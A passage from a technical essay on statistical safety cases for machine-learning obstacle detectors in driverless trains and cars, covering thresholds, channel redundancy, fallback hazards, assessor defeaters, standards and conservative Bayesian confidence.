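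The engineers can avoid the assumption by counting whole approaches to an obstacle instead of frames. An approach fails if the train detects the obstacle too late to stop. Counting approaches also removes the problem of correlated test frames, but each approach adds only one case to the sample, however many frames it contains.

The choice of unit changes the result. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. Among 25,200 frames they found 17 with a miss that could cause a severe collision, all within three episodes. The error rate was 0.07% per frame, below the 0.1% implied by a threshold of 0.999, but this still amounts to about 12 such frames per hour. On recordings of German motorways, cars were in a potentially dangerous situation about 20% of the time. Combining these figures gives one severe collision every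 25 minutes. Counting the three episodes instead of the 17 frames would increase the interval to more than two hours.

Oboril and colleagues note that a real car would have better perception than this academic detector, and that treating each frame as a new situation hides the difference between one long miss and many short ones. Their target was a million hours between severe collisions. By their method, that allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous frames per hour, or one frame in 3.6 billion at five frames a second.

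### Three modules on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues carry out the whole conversion for their driverless freight train. They define the hazard as the false "no obstacle" signal itself, which sets the last factor to 1. Each module in their detector has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, so a module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

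They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. According to the published figures they reviewed, no current method gets below 2%. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. They also assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice in 24 hours. The hazard rate of one module is then

2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The paper gives the product as 6 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the correct value. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report with two of the same authors, gives the correct value.

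A single module is therefore more than a thousand times too unreliable. Gleirscher and colleagues combine three modules, and the train proceeds only if all three report "no obstacle". The results below assume that all six channels fail independently.

| Design | Chance of missing an obstacle | Hazards per hour | Compared with 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times too high |
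| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
| Two modules, both must report "no obstacle" | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Twice too high |
| Three modules, all must report "no obstacle" | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 290 times lower |

This calculation uses no confidence score. Disagreement between modules triggers the braking, whereas the threshold argument relies on a low score to do so. The quality of the channels also matters surprisingly little. If each one missed 10% of obstacles, the rate for the three modules would still be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within the target.

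The calculation counts one classification per obstacle. Peleska and colleagues assume that the detector runs ten times a second but model a single request. They justify this by saying timestamps and buffers let the voter match the two channels' results, but that doesn't determine how often an obstacle gives the detector a chance to fail. On a literal reading, any false "no obstacle" signal is a hazard. An obstacle in view for ten seconds would then give the detector 100 chances to fail. With independent errors, the rate would rise to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ and the margin would fall from 290 to 3. If the train starts braking at the first detection and doesn't release the brakes, single misses are harmless and the true rate could be lower than the published one.

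### Whether the channels fail independently

Nearly all of the improvement from 0.04 to 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ comes from multiplying miss rates, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is invisible to all six channels, for instance a person in dark clothing at dusk. The hazard rate is then at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 830 times the target, and adding more modules of the same kind wouldn't lower it. To meet the target, all six channels together may miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. This means that when one channel misses an obstacle, the other five may all miss it too at most about once in 33,000 times.

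Littlewood and Strigini's objection that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs applies here too. Gleirscher and colleagues reply with a statistical test. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that each channel's result depended on, and a chi-squared test checks for an association between the two channels' pixels. If it finds one, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure; otherwise, they treat the misses as independent.

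Two good channels ought to fail this test, because when both correctly find an obstacle, both should rely on the pixels that show it, which produces an association. And finding no association in a few thousand images can't rule out an association small enough to affect only one miss in 33,000. Direct evidence would require at least one channel to detect the obstacle in each of about 2.5 million independent situations. A single train that met two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years.

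Gleirscher and colleagues allow for one common cause, bad weather. They expect at least one channel to detect it, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes and heavy snow looks like random noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. Light mist or a low sun may degrade all the cameras without producing either pattern. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding radar, laser or infrared sensors, which would help more than adding cameras because darkness doesn't affect them in the same way. Even then, as both groups acknowledge, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults.

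### Residual error in a trained network

The 4% per channel also needs evidence, and Peleska and colleagues develop a method for obtaining it. They analyse the trained network mathematically to divide the possible images into classes, each made up of images that the network treats alike. One class might contain images in which it correctly recognises a certain kind of obstacle, and another might contain obstacle images that it always mistakes for clear track. Testers then draw random images from a large database until they have covered every known class, and repeat this many times.

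The result is the sum of two probabilities. The first is the estimated probability of a dangerous miss, with an upper confidence limit. The second, p_u, is the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found. Peleska and colleagues assume that the network misses every obstacle in such a class.

To put an upper limit on p_u, they adapt the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every coupon in a set. If an unknown class existed and were not too rare, a long series of draws would probably have hit it. Gleirscher and colleagues first proposed this approach because plain random sampling needs too many images when error rates are very low. But the chance that n draws all miss the unknown class is (1 − p_u)^n, the same formula as for an error-free test. Showing that p_u is below one in a million therefore still takes about three million images.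 The classes help testers check that they have exercised the whole network but don't reduce the number of images needed.

The method therefore suits the modest error rates that the design assumes for each channel, and the reduction to 10⁻⁷ depends on the channels being independent. On this basis, Peleska and colleagues conclude that driverless freight and metro trains in open environments can be certified today, but high-speed passenger trains cannot. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report less success from the safe.trAIn project on a driverless regional train. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with unreliability in rare and difficult cases, and it did not address the network's uncertainty. Besides considering different trains, the two projects had different tasks. Peleska and colleagues calculated what a design would achieve if its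 assumptions hold, whereas safe.trAIn tried to collect the evidence for a safety case.

### Hazards of the fallback

So far the formula counts only errors above the threshold, on the assumption that the fallback is safe. Peleska and colleagues likewise write that false alarms "only impair availability". The assumption is reasonable for a freight train, because the signalling system keeps other trains at a distance, but it is wrong on a road. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, treats unintended braking as hazardous behaviour, because the vehicle behind may crash into the car or people inside may fall.

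An example in that standard requires unintended braking by an emergency braking system to be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. Betschinske and colleagues note that this is cautious in one respect, because not every sudden stop ends in a collision. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h a false alarm lasting one second leads to a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away, and they leave false alarms out of their motorway results. However, a fallback that brakes the car to a standstill lasts much longer than a second.

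The hazard rate therefore needs a second term:

fallback activations per hour × P(hazard | fallback)

A stricter threshold lowers the first term but raises this one. Suppose an automated car's missed detections cause four severe collisions per million hours. The car also brakes hard because of a low score once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a severe collision, so the total is five per million hours. Raising the threshold cuts the collisions from missed detections to one per million hours but makes the car brake hard ten times as often, which brings the total to eleven. Human drivers on German motorways have between seven and eight per million hours, according to the accident statistics that Oboril and colleagues use. The stricter threshold therefore makes the car less safe than a human driver, although it was safer before.

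Fallbacks can also be too frequent. At a coverage of 0.8 and ten images a second, 7,200 images an hour fall below the threshold, and a train that braked for each of them could not operate. The designers might make it brake only after five low scores in a row. If low scores occurred independently, it would still brake about nine times an hour. Waiting for the fifth image also takes up to half a second, in which the train covers 17 m without an accepted prediction. This violates the second premise, that the train acts only on scores at or above the threshold, so the engineers have to count errors for the complete braking rule rather than the threshold alone.

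Voting creates the same conflict. With three modules that must agree, one false alarm stops the train. Peleska and colleagues would prefer to let the train proceed when two of the three modules report "no obstacle", once the channels have improved. At a miss rate of 4% per channel, this rule gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, about six times the target. To meet the target, the miss rate per channel would have to fall to about 2.5%, again assuming independence.

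### Accurate outputs that contribute to hazards

Even a network that made no errors could contribute to a hazard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies the ways a learned component's output can lead the whole system into a dangerous state. The classification is based on whether the output is accurate and whether the component performs as its developers expected from their tests.

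| | Expected performance | Unexpected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate output | A car's network correctly locates lane markings, but they are old ones that roadworks have made invalid | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
| Output with an error | A network places the lane boundary farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane | An error that never appeared in testing, for instance because the operating conditions have changed |

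Traditional analysis lists the ways a component can fail and the effects of each failure. It can overlook the accurate outputs in the table because the component hasn't failed. Smith and colleagues want engineers to use their categories alongside that analysis. They think developers will prevent most hazards of the expected kind through better data and training, but will need to rely more on detection and recovery during operation for the unexpected kind.

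The network's output in the lane example would have counted as an error if the labellers had marked the old lines as invalid, but somebody would first have had to think of roadworks. Relabelling is harder to apply to the aircraft, which learned by trial and reward and has no correct answers to compare with. Better labels also don't help the train if a person standing beside the track steps onto it a second after the network has correctly reported "clear".

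An error rate can't include hazards that follow correct predictions, however many images the engineers label, so the hazard rate needs a third term for correct predictions that the system acts on. At a selective error of 0.1%, the system acts on 999 correct predictions for every wrong one. If a correct prediction is a thousandth as likely as a wrong one to lead to a hazard, correct predictions cause about as many hazards as errors do.

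## What safety assessors ask of the argument

The engineers' calculations can all be correct and their conclusion still false, because the calculations depend on facts outside them, such as whether the labels are accurate and the fallback works. Assessors therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater can concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. Suppose the safety case claims that accepted "clear" predictions are wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and cites 2,995 error-free images. A higher error rate in trial runs would count against the claim itself. If the labellers could see the network's predictions while they worked, the evidence is suspect, whatever the true error rate. If the images are good but come from a different line, the step from the evidence to the claim may not hold.

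The people who wrote the safety case are poorly placed to find such problems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers want to show that their system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that confirms it. The paper is about the most capable general-purpose AI models, but this point applies equally to a train. They recommend giving other people the goal of showing that the system is unsafe. The developers first look for weaknesses themselves, then experts elsewhere in the organisation do so, and finally outsiders. After each round the developers revise the safety case. In one example, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch.

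For the six premises of the argument from a threshold, an assessor's questions might look like this:

| Premise | Evidence to ask for | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score is calibrated | Mean score and accuracy of the accepted "clear" predictions at the threshold in use | Accuracy is lower than the mean score, or the only evidence is a small ECE |
| 2. The train acts only at or above t | Tests of the complete braking rule on the train's own hardware | The train waits for several low scores before it brakes |
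| 3. A finite sample has established calibration | Number of independent accepted cases, number of errors, proof that the threshold came first, an audit of the labels | The engineers chose the threshold on the same data, or most frames come from a few scenes |
| 4. Operation resembles the test | Weather, light and obstacles on the line compared with the test set | The train runs in snow and the test set contains none |
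| 5. The fallback is safe | A hazard analysis of sudden stops and their number per hour | The train can come to rest across a level crossing |
| 6. The engineers know the decision rate and the harmful share | Obstacles per hour, and misses counted over whole approaches | The calculation uses the error rate over all images as the chance of missing an obstacle |

If the engineers count errors above the threshold directly, they can drop the first premise, but the assessor will still ask about the other five.

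The second premise can fail, in a way that is easy to overlook, when developers train a network with one software library and deploy it with a lighter one that stores the weights at lower precision. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and want the engineers to repeat the verification on the deployment hardware. This is especially important with a threshold of 0.999, since a small change in the weights can move many scores across it.

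Developers can respond to a defeater in several ways. For example, if the test set contains no snow, they can collect snow images, suspend the service when it snows, or exclude snow from the claim. Suspending the service is probably the cheapest, but it adds the claim that the train recognises snow reliably, which the assessor also has to examine. If no response fully removes the doubt, they record what remains in the safety case as a residual doubt.

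Assessors can reasonably begin with the doubts that matter most. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts by how much they could lower confidence in the top claim, whether they break its logic, how likely they are to prove justified and how much work they need. By these criteria, the mistake in the last row of the table comes first, because it can make the hazard rate ten thousand times too low and an assessor can find it by reading one formula.

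### Weaknesses in context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, offer a more systematic way to search. They adopt an earlier proposal to write a separate confidence argument wherever a safety case asserts something without proving it. These assertions are of three kinds: that the context is right, that the evidence is trustworthy, and that the conclusion follows. For each assertion, the writers should give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining doubts and explain why those doubts are tolerable.

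The worked example is a network that recognises pedestrians, with a detector that warns of unfamiliar inputs. The context is weak because nobody can define "unfamiliar" without first defining what is familiar, which requires a full description of what pedestrians look like. The evidence is weak because truly unfamiliar inputs are rare, so tests of the detector depend on artificial ones. The inference may be the weakest part, because it depends on unfamiliar inputs causing a substantial share of the network's failures, and engineers often can't tell why a network failed. A detector could therefore pass every test and barely change the failure rate.

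Simplifying the task removes some of these weaknesses. Burton and Herd suggest detecting every obstacle, human or not, so that the engineers no longer need a complete definition of a pedestrian. This is already the task for the freight train.

Safety assessors rate the seriousness of a doubt on a four-level scale. The first two levels cover random variation and the precision of an estimate, which a confidence level can express. The third covers doubts about whether the evidence is complete and valid. The fourth covers doubts about whether anyone understands the process that produced the data, and at this level reliable numbers are no longer possible. An upper confidence bound on the selective error addresses only the first two levels. It does not address whether the test images represent the railway line, which is a third-level doubt, or whether the engineers have thought of everything that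 can appear on the track, which is a fourth-level doubt.

Burton and Herd add that in a complex environment nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in operation. They conclude that a safety case for machine learning needs statistical arguments, but the strength of those arguments depends on qualitative assumptions.

They think that current methods cannot produce a convincing safety case when the environment, the task and the network are all poorly understood. They think one might be possible if only the network is hard to understand and the task is simple and well defined. A fixed railway line is closer to meeting these conditions than city traffic is, which is a reason to restrict where the system may run before doing more statistical work. Operators could then relax the restrictions as they gain experience.

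### Standards and official guidance

AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, contains no rule for accepting a confidence threshold. A note on monitoring in the 2021 version mentions that a model can sometimes supply its own confidence value to the system, but the guidance doesn't require this value to be calibrated. The 2025 version, by Paterson and colleagues, doesn't discuss calibration either.

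AMLAS uses numerical error rates. In the 2025 example, Paterson and colleagues derive two requirements for the object detector of a car that has to detect stop signs. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and its probability of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame. At ten frames a second, the second requirement would allow up to 360 false signs an hour. The first does not limit how long a run of misses can last, so the car's safety also depends on how it combines frames.

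Paterson and colleagues then translate both requirements, along with a third about location, into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This standard measure for object detectors averages performance over many score thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rate at the one threshold the car uses. They acknowledge that developers must justify the figure by showing that it satisfies the original requirements. In Burton and Herd's terms, the translation is an asserted inference, and an assessor should ask for the error rates at the actual threshold instead of accepting the average.

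AMLAS's handling of test data partly helps the argument from a threshold. The developers never see the verification data, so they can't choose a threshold that happens to suit it. However, the people who collect that data deliberately include many difficult cases, which makes the raw error rate misleading.

Suppose the verification set has 1,000 accepted images in fog, with 20 errors, and 1,000 in clear weather, with none. The raw error rate is 1%. If fog accounts for 2% of the accepted images in operation, the estimated operational error rate is 0.02 × 2% = 0.04%. But the 1,000 error-free images support an upper bound no lower than 0.3% for clear weather, where the train makes 98% of its decisions. The engineers therefore need more clear-weather images before they can support a limit of 0.1%.

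EN 50129, the railway standard, uses numerical hazard rates, but as the freight-train analysis acknowledges, it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. The authority must therefore agree before a neural network's calculated error rate can count towards the target. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal. According to Burton and Herd, these can be numerical, such as an accident rate, and engineers then divide them among subsystems such as perception. They describe ISO 21448 as the basis for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and was still in development when they wrote.

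UL 4600 centers on the safety case. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the standard as requiring evidence and logical reasoning for every safety claim. A manufacturer could offer a calibrated score as part of that evidence, but would have to defend each step from the score to the hazard rate.

The National Academies are the most favourable to calibration. They find that learned components need to represent their uncertainty in a calibrated way, mainly because the system has to decide what to do when it is unsure. For example, if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better look. This use depends on the value of the score itself, unlike the argument from a threshold.

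The National Academies also write that calibration takes comparatively little data. This may be true of fitting a correction such as temperature scaling, but not of checking the result at a threshold of 0.999. They insist that the calibration data match deployment conditions as closely as possible, and want engineers to measure error rates and calibration separately in each operating scenario.

Assessors are sceptical of the fourth premise. A system can check whether it is still within its intended domain, but a check that uses machine learning makes errors too. Estimates of how well a system detects novel objects depend on the assumption that the novel objects known today are representative of future ones, which nobody can test before deployment. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical assumptions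 that give too little weight to rare events.

### Meeting a limit and reducing risk further

Even a hazard rate below the tolerable rate may not satisfy an assessor. Many safety regimes also require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means a developer has to adopt any further safety measure whose cost is reasonable for the improvement it brings.

A fixed limit and the ALARP principle guard against different mistakes. A sign recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable price, but it would still be too dangerous to control a car alone, and only a fixed limit rules it out. Such a limit can come from comparison with an existing system, human drivers or the ordinary risk of dying from other causes. If a detector meets its limit but a cheap change, such as averaging several networks, would halve its errors, ALARP requires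 the developers to make that change.

The two claims also need different evidence. To show that the system meets the limit, engineers need a final test on representative data that played no part in development. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, they need a record of what they tried and why they stopped. They stopped too soon if another round of training would still reduce errors for little time or money.

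Improving calibration mostly provides this second kind of evidence. A developer who has compared several methods and adopted the best one has shown diligence, but good practice doesn't establish an error rate of 0.1%. Nor does a successful final test show whether the developer could easily have built a better network. An assessor should be wary of a safety case that uses one kind of evidence to make up for a lack of the other.

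Engineers can choose a higher confidence level for the final test if the function is more critical. At 99.99%, supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 9,206 error-free cases instead of 2,995. The additional cases reduce the risk that a good result was due to chance, but an assessor's remaining doubts are usually not about chance.

### Why a 95% bound is not 95% assurance confidence

The same 2,995 images also support a much weaker limit on the selective error, 1%. A network with an error rate of 1% would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing the test. No assessor would be that sure that the error is below 1%, because the labels might be wrong or the images might come from the wrong line. The confidence level accounts only for chance in sampling the images and assumes that the rest of the test is sound.

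Even if everything else is in order, the probability that the claim is true can differ from the 95% confidence level. An authority might receive 1,000 networks for testing, of which 100 have an error rate of 0.01% and 900 are just above the limit of 0.1%. To pass, each network has to classify 2,995 images without an error. About 74 of the 100 better networks pass, and so do about 45 (5%) of the others. Only 62% of the 119 networks that pass meet the limit, although every one of them has a valid 95% bound.

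An assessor's belief after the test should therefore depend on what there was reason to believe before it. Bayesian statistics represents this earlier belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates. An assessor can seldom justify a complete distribution, and one chosen for convenience could assume most of the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, for instance a probability θ that the error rate is at most ε, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. For a test without errors, this prior places the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit b. After n error-free cases, the probability that the error rate is at most b is then at least

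θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, the results are:

| Earlier belief that the error rate is at most 0.01% | Belief in the 0.1% limit after 2,995 error-free cases | Error-free cases for a belief of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |

The first row reproduces the authority's 1,000 networks. The engineers need fewer test cases than the usual 2,995 if they have strong earlier evidence. If they have no earlier evidence, θ is zero and no number of error-free cases is enough, because the true error rate might be just above the limit.

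Engineers who use the method need to explain where θ comes from. The best source is probably a record of similar networks, built by the same process, whose error rates became known through long use. A new design has no such record, and an engineer's general feeling that the network is good is a weak substitute.

The worst prior becomes very harsh if the test contains an error. It can then place the probability θ on a perfect network, which could not have made the error, so all the belief moves to networks above the limit. To avoid this, the engineers have to assume a minimum error rate. For example, a test of 4,742 cases with one error supports the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence. If the engineers were 50% sure beforehand that the network met the limit, the same test lowers that belief to about 10% with a minimum of one in a million, but raises it slightly, to 52%, with a minimum of one in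 100,000. A result that depends so heavily on an arbitrary minimum is of little use by itself, and running a larger test is more convincing than arguing about the minimum.

Conservative Bayesian inference still assumes that the test cases are independent and represent the operational distribution. If the cases don't represent that distribution, the assessor has to weight the error count by how often each condition occurs, as in the fog example, and the simple formula no longer applies. The method is better than the 95% bound at expressing what an assessor can believe based on the sample, but it can't establish whether the snow sensor works.

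### Putting a number on the whole safety case

Some researchers also want to calculate assurance confidence for the complete argument. Barrett and colleagues compare the task to judging a weather forecaster. The forecast may be a probability, and how far to trust the forecaster is a separate question. For the train, the error rate is the forecast, and assurance confidence is how far to trust the people and methods that produced it.

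The two numbers interact in an awkward way. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the selective error is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, every accepted prediction is wrong if the claim fails. The probability that the next one is wrong could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 5.1%

Nearly all of this comes from the doubt about the claim, so making the claimed error rate smaller would hardly lower the result. A second, weaker claim lowers it far more. If the assessor is certain that the error rate is at most 1% even if the first claim is false, the result drops to about 0.15%.

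Doubts also accumulate across premises. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95% confidence in its main claim required 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. The argument from a threshold has six premises. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, adding up the doubts guarantees only 70% confidence that all six are true.

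Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high figures for each component will be very hard to justify. They add that the result depends on the structure of the argument and might improve with several independent lines of support for the same claim. A train with a separate radar obstacle detector might benefit in this way, provided the two lines of evidence don't share a weakness.

Experts give widely varying answers when asked to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues instead asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to estimate a probability, showed them a summary of the answers, and repeated this for up to five rounds. On 100 selected forecasting questions, the combined answers were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a website where people make predictions.

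They then applied the method to eight possible defeaters of the cyber misuse case, and it rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely to hold. The standard deviation over ten repetitions was at most seven percentage points, so the procedure is repeatable, which is useful if a regulator wants to check it. The estimates could still be inaccurate, since copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Success on general forecasting questions is also limited evidence that the method can assess doubts in a safety case, where the right answer may never become known.

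The calculation that combines the probabilities can also go wrong. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes how Graydon and Holloway re-examined twelve published methods. They changed the example safety cases and checked whether the calculated belief changed sensibly. For every method whose examples they could reproduce, they found changes that led to unrealistic values. Sometimes belief in the conclusion stayed high even though a crucial premise was false.

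This can happen because the usual calculation includes the probability that the conclusion is true even if a premise fails. Suppose an assessor believes with a probability of 80% that all the premises hold, and that the conclusion then follows with a probability of 95%. The assessor also guesses that the train has a 70% chance of being safe if some premise is false. The total is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90

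If an inspection shows that a premise is false, the calculated belief falls only to 70%, a guess that no argument supports. Nešić and colleagues leave out the second term and calculate a lower limit. In the example, this limit is 76% before the inspection and zero afterwards. Zero means that this argument no longer gives any reason to think the train is safe, not that the train is certainly dangerous.

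Nešić and colleagues also define what it means for a claim to be true in its context, and require the safety case to meet rules of form before anyone calculates a belief. When they repeated Graydon and Holloway's changes, their method gave the values they expected. Their approach corrects the arithmetic, but the inputs are still judgements. Burton and Herd similarly object that numerical methods in general depend on reliable confidence values for each element, when those values are uncertain and subjective.

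Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures, but think that trying to do so improves a safety case, because developers have to state their doubts and can see which ones matter most. Numbers can also help developers decide when further work is no longer worthwhile. Rough figures are enough for these purposes. If the doubt about labels is ten times the doubt about sampling, developers should spend the next month checking labels, even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of two.

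The figures must meet a higher standard when they inform a deployment decision, because a calculated 96% can look like a pass when the inputs could equally have produced 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues use, suggest that anyone who wants a probabilistic result about a system should include the probability in the claim and argue for it explicitly. The train's safety case would then claim a maximum hazard rate and state the sample sizes and assumptions behind it, and the assessor could describe the remaining doubts in words.
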